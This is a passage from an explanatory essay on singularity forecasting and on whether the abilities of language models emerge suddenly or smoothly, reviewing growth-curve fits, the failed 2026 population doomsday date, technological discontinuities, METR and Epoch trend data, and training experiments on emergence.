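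Ord proves that a loop of this kind has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Generation times that shrink as 1/*n* rule out a singularity even if ability multiplies enormously at each step. If they shrink as 1/*n*^1.01, adding just 1/*n* to ability at each step is enough to produce one.

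In an example the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster machines achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take three years and ten and a half months, but after that speed doubles every month. It never becomes infinite, but it grows 4,096-fold a year.

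Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, the quantity that also set the pace of Fermi's reactor. In the sequence he considers plausible, growth accelerates while AI takes over research, settles into a much faster exponential when the generation time cannot fall further, and finally levels off. This weakens the case for a literal singularity but offers little reassurance to anyone worried about speed. A tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would still produce a decade's worth of human research each year.

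### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who communicate can cooperate against hazards, so a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate. The best fit had a φ very close to 2:

*N* = 179 billion/(*T* − *t*)^0.99,

where *T* is 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit itself had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

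The date has now passed. For the middle of 2025 the formula gives 131 billion people, 16 times the 8.23 billion in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The next table compares the formula with the years in which the population reached each billion, as listed in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). For the last column, 1/*N* falls linearly with time when φ is 2, so two observations, *N*₁ at *t*₁ and *N*₂ at *t*₂, give the date when *N* becomes infinite as *t*₂ + *N*₁(*t*₂ − *t*₁)/(*N*₂ − *N*₁).

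| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Date of infinity implied by this row and the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 | – |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | 2050 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 2059 |
| 2025 | 8.23 | 131 | 2095 |

The formula predicted the size of the population well for more than thirty years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, finds that it held until the 1990s. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still larger than the formula predicted in 1994.

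The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1963, at just over 2 per cent a year, and it fell below 1 per cent by 2020, as Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula required about 1.6 per cent in 1963 and nearly 16 per cent in 2020. In the 1960s the population was growing faster than the formula, and the lead it built up hid the later slowdown for about three decades by keeping the population close to the formula's curve.

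Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a model that shows why this mattered. In it, more people produce more inventions, which allow the world to feed more people. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so all the gains go into population, and φ comes out as 2. Once families had fewer children as they became richer, higher output no longer led to faster population growth.

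An AI version of the loop might not break there, because a company can use revenue to run more copies of a program without waiting for people to raise children. Heylighen also argues that fewer children, each with more education, could keep technology accelerating. The failed date is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, but better evidence against extrapolating a curve just because it has fitted two thousand years of data.

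### Refitting the curve

Better data contradict the view of von Foerster and colleagues that the pattern was so regular that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that one curve does not fit them all. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then slowly accelerated. The curve that fits the record up to 1700 becomes infinite in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and the curve that fits the data from 1700 to 2000 becomes infinite in 2030. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect records would have been wrong by about eleven centuries because the mechanism was about to change.

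Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The formula is symmetrical about the peak, so it also predicts that the population will fall back to its 1998 level by 2062. Data up to 2023 cannot establish that decline. The Statistics Times estimate for July 2026, 8.30 billion, is already above the predicted maximum, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

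Johansen and Sornette had data up to about 2000 and arrived at a later date, 2052, give or take ten years. They also used estimates of world economic output and several stock-market indices, and concluded that all of these indicated the same period. When they fitted a simple curve to population without fixing the date in advance, the best fit gave 2078. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up towards the critical date, with peaks, for example, 400, 200 and 100 years before it. Some models of cracking materials produce this pattern. But adding oscillations makes almost any curve fit better, and they concede that for records this short and noisy, many different solutions fit almost equally well.

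They interpret the date as a critical point, at which growth gives way abruptly to a new regime, as in a phase transition, and do not expect infinite population or wealth. They say the peak in population growth, in 1970 by their data, suggests that the transition has already begun. This makes the theory hard to test, because continued acceleration would have supported the date, and the slowdown counts as the start of the transition. Yakovenko adds that in one of their tests they chose the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 arbitrarily, and that the small differences between the resulting exponents are within the accuracy of the data.

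### Cities and the need for faster innovation

Most of these fits infer acceleration from the historical curve. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) looks for the source of acceleration by comparing cities of different sizes. It assumes that a quantity *Y* is proportional to *N*^β, where *N* is population, and measures β for many quantities. For new patents in 331 American cities β was 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many patents. For petrol stations it was 0.77, so the larger city has only about 1.7 times as many. People also walk faster in large cities, by about 23 per cent for each tenfold increase in population.

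Their growth equation divides a city's resources between looking after its residents and adding new ones:

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^β − (*R*/*E*)*N*.

*R* is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person per unit of time, *E* is the amount needed to add one, and *Y*₀ sets the level of resources. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually consumes all the resources and growth stops. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, the first term dominates and the population grows to infinity at a finite date. Resources run out before then, which leads to Sandberg's "complexity disaster" unless a major innovation resets the equation.

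The time available before the next crisis shrinks roughly as *N*^(1−β). With β at 1.15, a city that has grown tenfold has 29 per cent less time, for example 35 years instead of 50. Innovation must therefore accelerate in this model, but only gently, at least until innovations have allowed the population to grow by many factors of ten.

The measurements of β are the strongest part of the study. The inference from them to a singularity is much weaker, because the measurements compare different cities at about the same time, while the equation describes one city as it grows. New York may produce more patents per head than a small town because inventors move there, in which case the whole country would gain less from growing than the comparison suggests.

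### The logistic alternative

Sceptics use the logistic curve, d*X*/d*t* = *rX*(*K* − *X*), which starts as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling *K*. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, collected turning points in the history of life and technology from several sources. He assumed that each had added complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next. A logistic curve fitted best, and it put the present about halfway up, where growth begins to slow. Kurzweil plotted the same turning points and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade.

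Neither result deserves much weight, because people remember more about recent times and see recent events as more important, so any list of turning points will appear to speed up towards the present. Sandberg mentions an even bolder attempt by Gerald Hawkins, who fitted a formula to five "mindsteps" in human thought and found that they converged on the year 2053.

Better data might not settle the matter. A logistic curve falls below its initial exponential by the fraction *X*/*K*, so at 7 per cent of its ceiling it is only 7 per cent lower. The population estimates of 1960 typically differed from the fitted curve by the same percentage. From 7 per cent of its ceiling, the logistic takes less than four of its original doubling times to reach its midpoint. Growth might therefore be nearly halfway to its ceiling by the time an observer could be confident that the ceiling existed.

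Curves that accelerate are just as hard to separate at the start. In the table of solutions above, the three values after ten years differ by about 3 per cent, although one curve becomes infinite forty years later. Adjusting *g* to improve each fit would make the differences smaller still. Ord shows that statistics alone cannot solve this problem, because a singularity depends on what happens at levels that nobody has reached yet. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, with the rate rising by ten points every month, never becomes infinite, although its early growth looks like an approach to infinity. A forecast needs evidence about the mechanism, such as how short the generation time can become.

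### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for discontinuities in 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives. Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group extended each trend's past progress as a straight line or an exponential, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. It counted a gain of ten years or more as a discontinuity. Ten events were worth over a century of progress and stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

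Nuclear weapons, the most famous of the ten, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives, and no earlier explosive fell between the two. The transatlantic telegraph cables are also on the list, partly because of geography. A cable that stops halfway across the ocean carries no messages, so gradual progress in laying cable became useful all at once.

Many of the 37 trends were included because somebody suspected a jump, so the ten large jumps found among them don't show how often jumps normally occur. The study does refute the claim that technology never jumps, and it shows that a jump in one measure may leave broader measures almost unchanged. For example, the atomic bomb transformed war, but there is no comparable jump in world economic output.

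Hanson's argument that most innovation comes in small pieces explains this difference. If a year's progress is the sum of 10,000 independent improvements, and the standard deviation of their sizes is about equal to the mean, the total typically varies by about 1 per cent through chance. With four improvements, it would vary by about 50 per cent. Progress across a whole economy resembles the first case, while the record for the largest ship may depend on one project.

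The argument also requires that no single improvement dominate the total. If the sizes of improvements follow a power law with an exponent below 2, the largest one makes up a substantial share of the total however many there are, and the sum never becomes smooth. The research Hanson cites suggests that the largest innovations do not dominate in this way. Someone who expects a single discovery to set off an intelligence explosion has to show why AI research would be different.

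Hanson's own history of the world economy is less gradual than this argument might suggest. A sequence of three exponentials fits estimates of output over two million years better than a single curve heading for infinity. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition between eras took less than the previous era's doubling time. If a fourth era brought a speed-up as large as either of the last two, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

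In these transitions the growth rate rises quickly but output does not jump. They are the best historical support for a sudden singularity, because they happened to the whole economy and not just to one machine. But there are only two transitions between the three eras, the data for the earliest one are extremely rough, and neither shows what AI would do.

### Does AI progress jump?

The AI research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of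 tasks.

The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The group reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, against a previous best of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the new record equals a little over four months of progress. This was faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later.

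The clearest candidate for a jump is in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing its skill at breaking into software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

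None of these is a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, since seven months is far short of ten years. But the standard is very demanding when the trend is steep, so progress can overwhelm people without producing a discontinuity. Doubling a record that had been rising by 1 per cent a year represents 70 years of progress, whereas doubling METR's time horizon represents 3.6 months. To count as a ten-year discontinuity, a model would have to extend the horizon about ten-billion-fold in one step, to tasks that take a person tens of millions of years.

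The evidence therefore shows fast growth overall, with a modest jump in one skill. That jump may matter a great deal to those who have to respond. If a company needs a year to repair its software and has planned for the usual trend, an attacker's tool that arrives seven months early removes more than half of that time.

A shrinking doubling time for METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can finish, would not establish that a singularity is approaching. METR's first study, in 2025, had found a doubling about every seven months. If each doubling from now on took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in three years. Ord explains that an infinite horizon would mean only that the model never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses. The model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another model might do the same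 work with far less computing power. Ord's condition for a singularity concerns how quickly one generation of AI can build the next, and Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report this.

Broad measures can also hide discontinuities. An index that combines many tests would barely move if a model suddenly acquired one ability, even an important one.

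## Training experiments: do the abilities of language models appear suddenly?

A combined index can hide such a leap, so researchers also study abilities one at a time. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as models get larger. In 2022 several researchers reported that some abilities appear only above a certain size instead of improving smoothly. Others replied that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

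### Three-digit addition

OpenAI tested its GPT-3 models on arithmetic in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each prompt contained a few worked sums followed by a new one. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent right, and a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent.

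*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
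| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Beating chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million |

The Word in Context benchmark is the best example of a surprising improvement. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design and three times as many parameters.

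The model size at which an ability appears can change with training. When models had extra training on addition, writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit sums at a model size thousands of times smaller than GPT-3 needed for five-digit sums. GPT-3's largest gain in addition was between its models with 13 and 175 billion parameters. There was no model between those sizes, so nobody can tell whether the ability jumped or climbed steeply.

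### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the reported jumps came from the choice of score. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully right | Fifty-token answers fully right |
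|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The same calculation makes GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic look much less abrupt. If every answer has four digits, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 32, 53 and 95 per cent per digit. The whole-answer score rises by 6 percentage points per doubling of model size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by 19 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion. Over the same two ranges, the per-digit gain falls from 19 points per doubling to 11.

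A pass mark can also make gradual improvement look sudden. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of its size, but the test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1.

Under this explanation there is no discontinuity, but people who need complete answers still see a sudden improvement. If an AI agent has to get fifty steps right to finish a job, raising its accuracy per step from 95 to 99 per cent raises its success rate from 8 to 61 per cent. Such an improvement is easier to predict, however, because forecasters can extrapolate the accuracy per step, which changes more smoothly.

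Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six of their tasks, the loss improved with model size while accuracy stayed near chance. But they pointed out that abilities also appeared abruptly on many classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option, so there is no long answer to get wrong.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this reply on MMLU and a second multiple-choice test, using three scores: accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With four options, the Brier score is 0.75 for a model that gives each a probability of 25 per cent, and 0.12 for a model that gives the correct option 70 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. All three scores began to improve only once the model's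 general loss had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence for a threshold that does not depend on the score, but weaker evidence for a jump, since a curve that stays flat and then starts to climb may be continuous, like the growth of a giant component.

Smooth scores can also mislead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) criticises one of the alternative scores Schaeffer's team used, which averages the errors in the separate digits. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is much closer.

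Another explanation is that many of the abilities have a common cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attributed the abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Several abilities might then appear together because models had become better at using examples.

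Barez, Wu and colleagues concluded in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth scores, in the loss on single examples and inside networks during training. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and the makeup of its vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

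### Training the same model hundreds of times

A training run starts from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. Most studies of model size train only one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with 200 different seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers, which were longer than any they had seen.

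At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose fairly gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

This can make a smooth change look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and a researcher trains one model at each size. In about 57 per cent of cases, the researcher will see failures up to some size and successes at every larger one. The switch looks like a critical size, but it could occur at a different size with another set of seeds.

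Zhao and colleagues also scored each model by its largest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous measure, and still found two clusters, so the clusters do not come from all-or-nothing scoring. Each model either learned the method or did not, which counts against Schaeffer's explanation for these tasks.

There was also a real threshold. No run succeeded in the smallest models, and a cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Successful runs became the majority only in larger models. Someone who trained one model per size would therefore probably overestimate the size that the ability requires. This matters if the ability is dangerous, because a model may lack it only by chance, and a second run at the same size might produce it.

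Larger models sometimes succeeded less often. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per model size. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, but over part of that range fewer runs succeeded.

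Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times per mixture with the smaller model. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent the scores formed two clusters, and above 20 per cent all 80 models scored around chance or better. The larger model already did so at 10 per cent.

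Random guessing on a four-option question scores 25 per cent on average, and a model scores near zero only if it fails to answer in the required form. The clusters therefore differ mostly in whether the models had learned to pick an option, which is a modest ability.

A grammar experiment showed that making models larger can make the results of separate training runs differ more. To turn "The cat that can swim is asleep" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A model might wrongly learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which here is "can". The training questions fitted both rules, and the test questions distinguished between them. Most three-layer models followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong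 rule.

Researchers can also look for an ability before it appears. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and others, who found that some abilities appear in smaller models if researchers train them specifically on the task. A developer could use such training to check whether the next model might have an ability. Nobody has shown that the proportions found in small networks hold for the largest ones, which companies cannot afford to train hundreds of times.

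### Attention patterns

Two clusters of results suggest that the successful networks differ internally from the others. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They studied Pythia, a public family of models with copies, or checkpoints, saved throughout training. Their sample had ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

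One task was to finish repeating a string of symbols. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. In a given model, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 per cent of the run, but it may have been gradual within that interval.

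To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the earlier model on the same text but replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later model. After trying every head, they selected the 16 whose patterns most changed the probability of the correct answer and replaced all 16 together. The earlier model then gained most of the missing performance, although its parameters had not changed.

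Two kinds of head were important, and neither can complete a repeated sequence alone. Suppose the text is 7 4 9 2 7 4 9, and the next symbol should be 2. One head links each symbol to the one before it, so the position of the 2 carries the information "comes after 9". The other head starts from the final 9, finds the position that carries this information and copies the 2. An ability that depends on two parts working together may therefore appear abruptly when the second part forms.

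The intervention shows that attention was the main thing missing. It does not create abilities from nothing, because it supplied a pattern already learned through further training. Baherwani and colleagues found similar results for three other tasks, including completing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

They chose the heads using a single example of each task, and the results varied between examples. For copying, the most important heads for two strings overlapped by about 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen heads. Models also learned different strings at different times. A score averaged over many strings would therefore rise more smoothly than the score on any one string.

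Synthetic tasks allowed more control. In one, the input is 16 bits, and each output bit depends on three of them. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and otherwise 0. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help predict the output, so learning part of the pattern barely lowers the loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply as the network learned which inputs determine another output bit.

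There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Networks that had to find the right eight made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention heads towards the correct inputs, training finished in under 1,000 steps. The delay came from searching for the correct inputs, and the calculation that followed was easy.

Another task used cellular automata like Wolfram's, with four possible values per cell. Each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the network had to work out from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. Learning was smooth with short rows. Longer rows made the relevant cells harder to find, though the rule itself was no harder. The loss stayed flat for longer and fell more abruptly as row length increased, and with 512 cells no network improved within 10,000 training steps.

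Other research shows that a network's performance can jump suddenly even when its internals change gradually. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned useful internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly became better at copying, and their combined effect produced a sharp rise in performance.

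A developer who monitored such gradual changes might notice an ability forming before any test of behaviour detected it. But researchers have usually learned what to measure by studying the finished mechanism, and only then measured it in earlier checkpoints. They can't do this for an ability that nobody has seen yet. Barez and colleagues warn that if an ability can appear after slightly more training, testing an unfinished model gives limited assurance about the final one.

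All the Pythia models in these experiments have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple ones, such as copying a string, which is far easier than designing a better AI system. It is not known whether more sophisticated abilities also depend on a few attention patterns.

### Learning as percolation

Researchers can use percolation theory to calculate where such a threshold should be. Lubana and colleagues applied it to a small transformer that learned an artificial language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties belonged to ten separate classes, and a sentence could combine only members of the same class.

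In the percolation model, the nodes are entities and properties, and two nodes are linked if they appear together in the training data. Suppose the data include "the man walks", "the man is calm" and "the lawyer is calm", but never "the lawyer walks". A path runs from "lawyer" to "calm" to "man" to "walks", and a neural network that can follow such paths can infer that lawyers walk. If no path connects "lawyer" to "rings", the network has no basis for inferring that lawyers ring. Generalisation should therefore begin when scattered clusters of linked nodes join into a giant component.

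The reasoning behind the threshold is the same as for a chain reaction. Suppose there are *E* entities and *K* properties, and each possible entity–property pair is linked with probability *p*. Each entity then leads to about *pK* properties, and each of these leads to about *pE* further entities. Two steps therefore multiply the number of entities by about *p*²*EK*, and a giant component forms when this exceeds 1, which happens at about √(*EK*) links. Each class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 402 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

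The transformer learned in three phases. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling sentences and writing sentences from given words. At around 10,000 steps, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptive properties, and its score eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising the pairs in the training data would have given at most 20 per cent, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

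The theory correctly predicted how this last threshold would move. When Lubana and colleagues changed the number of properties, *K*, the improvement began after a number of steps proportional to √*K*, so four times as many properties required twice as much training. The prediction fitted much worse for unscrambling sentences about descriptive properties. There, the number of steps before improvement began grew as *K* to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

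The theory also does not predict the step at which the ability should appear, because it does not specify how many exposures to a pair a model needs to form a usable link. If a few were enough, the model would have learned up to 15 per cent of the pairs in a class by step 10,000, about 60 times the threshold share. If percolation is the right explanation, a usable link must therefore take many exposures to form.

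Even where the percolation model works, it predicts a continuous rise rather than a jump, because the giant component grows from zero. The transformer's score for descriptive properties rose even more gradually, roughly as the logarithm of the amount of training. The experiment supports the idea that a network can start to generalise at a definite point, but improvement after that point may be slow.

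### Many jumps, one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests why the overall loss falls smoothly even if individual abilities arrive abruptly. It proposes that knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and networks learn those first.

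Suppose the *k*th most useful quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1). After a network has learned the first *n* quanta, the remaining avoidable loss comes from the later ones, whose shares add up to a total roughly proportional to *n* to the power −α, a smooth power law. If α is 0.4 and the supply of quanta is unlimited, the thousandth quantum matters for about one prediction in 50,000. Learning it may greatly improve performance on one kind of problem but barely change the average.

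Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 small puzzles, in which a network had to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the puzzles in the training data followed a power law with an α of 0.4. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, or received more data, they learned more puzzles, roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on each puzzle fell sharply once the network or the data set was large enough, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve, although the puzzles were designed to have separate parts.

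The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million tokens. For a few tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it dropped at several. They interpret these gradual improvements as the combined effect of several quanta, but concede that a simpler explanation might be that the underlying learning is smooth.

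They also tried to identify the quanta by sorting 10,000 predictions into groups for which the smallest model seemed to use similar parts of its network. In one group, for example, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the two figures are compatible. But this is not a demanding test, because the corresponding values of α, 0.08 and 0.24, imply very different rates of improvement.

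*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival account, the Domino model, in which learning one skill triggers the learning of the next. The quantisation model implies that loss should fall faster with model size than with training time, whereas the Domino model implies that it should fall at the same rate with both. The Domino model's prediction fits published results somewhat better, though it also fails in some cases.

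Both sides of the singularity debate can use the quantisation model. People who expect sudden change can argue that the next important ability can't be predicted from a smooth average. Those who expect gradual change can answer that work as varied as AI research draws on thousands of skills, so models should get a little better at it with each skill they learn.

Which of them is right depends on how the skills combine. If a task uses 20 skills and each one helps separately, performance rises in 20 small steps, but if success requires all 20, performance stays at zero until the last one arrives. The second case resembles the ten-token answer, except that here the individual skills also appear abruptly. AI research probably includes both kinds of work. A slightly better method for choosing training data is useful by itself, whereas an automated laboratory may produce nothing until every step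 in its process works.

The model also provides no basis for expecting progress to accelerate. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to how often it is useful. If so, with α at 0.4, the two-thousandth quantum would take about 2.6 times as much training as the thousandth. New abilities would appear abruptly but at longer and longer intervals, unless developers kept adding computing power or found better methods.

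### Whether a sudden gain is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling these gains emergent merely because they are sudden. They give the example of an unfinished computer program that does nothing useful until somebody adds the final loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call that emergence. They also doubt the comparison with boiling water, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers billions of parameters and a vast, highly structured body of text.

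The training text matters because a language model's new ability may simply reflect what the text contained. Emergence in systems that learn their structure from outside, as language models do, is called "knowledge-in", as opposed to the "knowledge-out" emergence of systems such as crystals. Knowledge-in emergence is possible, but a graph of test scores is not enough to establish it. Researchers have to look inside the network for the simpler organisation that explains the ability.

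Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that emergence typically involves at least some of them. The findings on attention patterns meet several of these conditions, at least in part.

| Condition | What it requires | Attention-pattern findings |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description. | Partly met. Larger models form the patterns earlier and more reliably, but some small ones form them too. |
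| Criticality | A rapid change produces a new organisation. | Met during training, as far as the spacing of checkpoints can show. |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation. | Partly met. "Find the last occurrence and copy what followed" summarises many parameters, but the important heads vary between examples. |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities. | Not tested. |
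| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with others. | Partly met. Some of the same heads help to copy different strings, which is a narrow kind of transfer. |

This is better evidence of emergence than the 2022 accuracy curves, because it connects the change in behaviour to a change in organisation. Nobody programmed the copying mechanism, but text often repeats itself, so training to predict text rewards copying. If this is emergence at all, it is clearly knowledge-in emergence.

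Lubana and colleagues propose a similar standard. They call an ability emergent if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve at once, and the network has just learned a structure in the data that those tasks need. Their transformer met all three conditions when it learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. But their definition requires rapid improvement, which Krakauer and colleagues consider optional.

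Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent abilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many abilities, but it cannot adapt one of them to a new kind of problem. They reserve "intelligence" for solving many problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. In September 2025 they considered this unproven in language models. Some evidence for it came in 2026, when OpenAI's model used one trick to solve two mathematical problems in distant fields. We cannot tell from the published proofs whether the model stores that trick internally as one compact idea.

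Researchers still have no theory of which tasks a language model can learn simply by getting larger and which require its internal structure to reorganise. So forecasters cannot predict from the next model's size alone which of its new abilities will appear suddenly.

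## Field studies: networks of interacting AI agents

Training experiments study one model at a time, but some writers on the singularity expect superintelligence to come from a network of many people or machines that are unexceptional individually but far more intelligent together. Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gave researchers a large network of machines in which to look for this.

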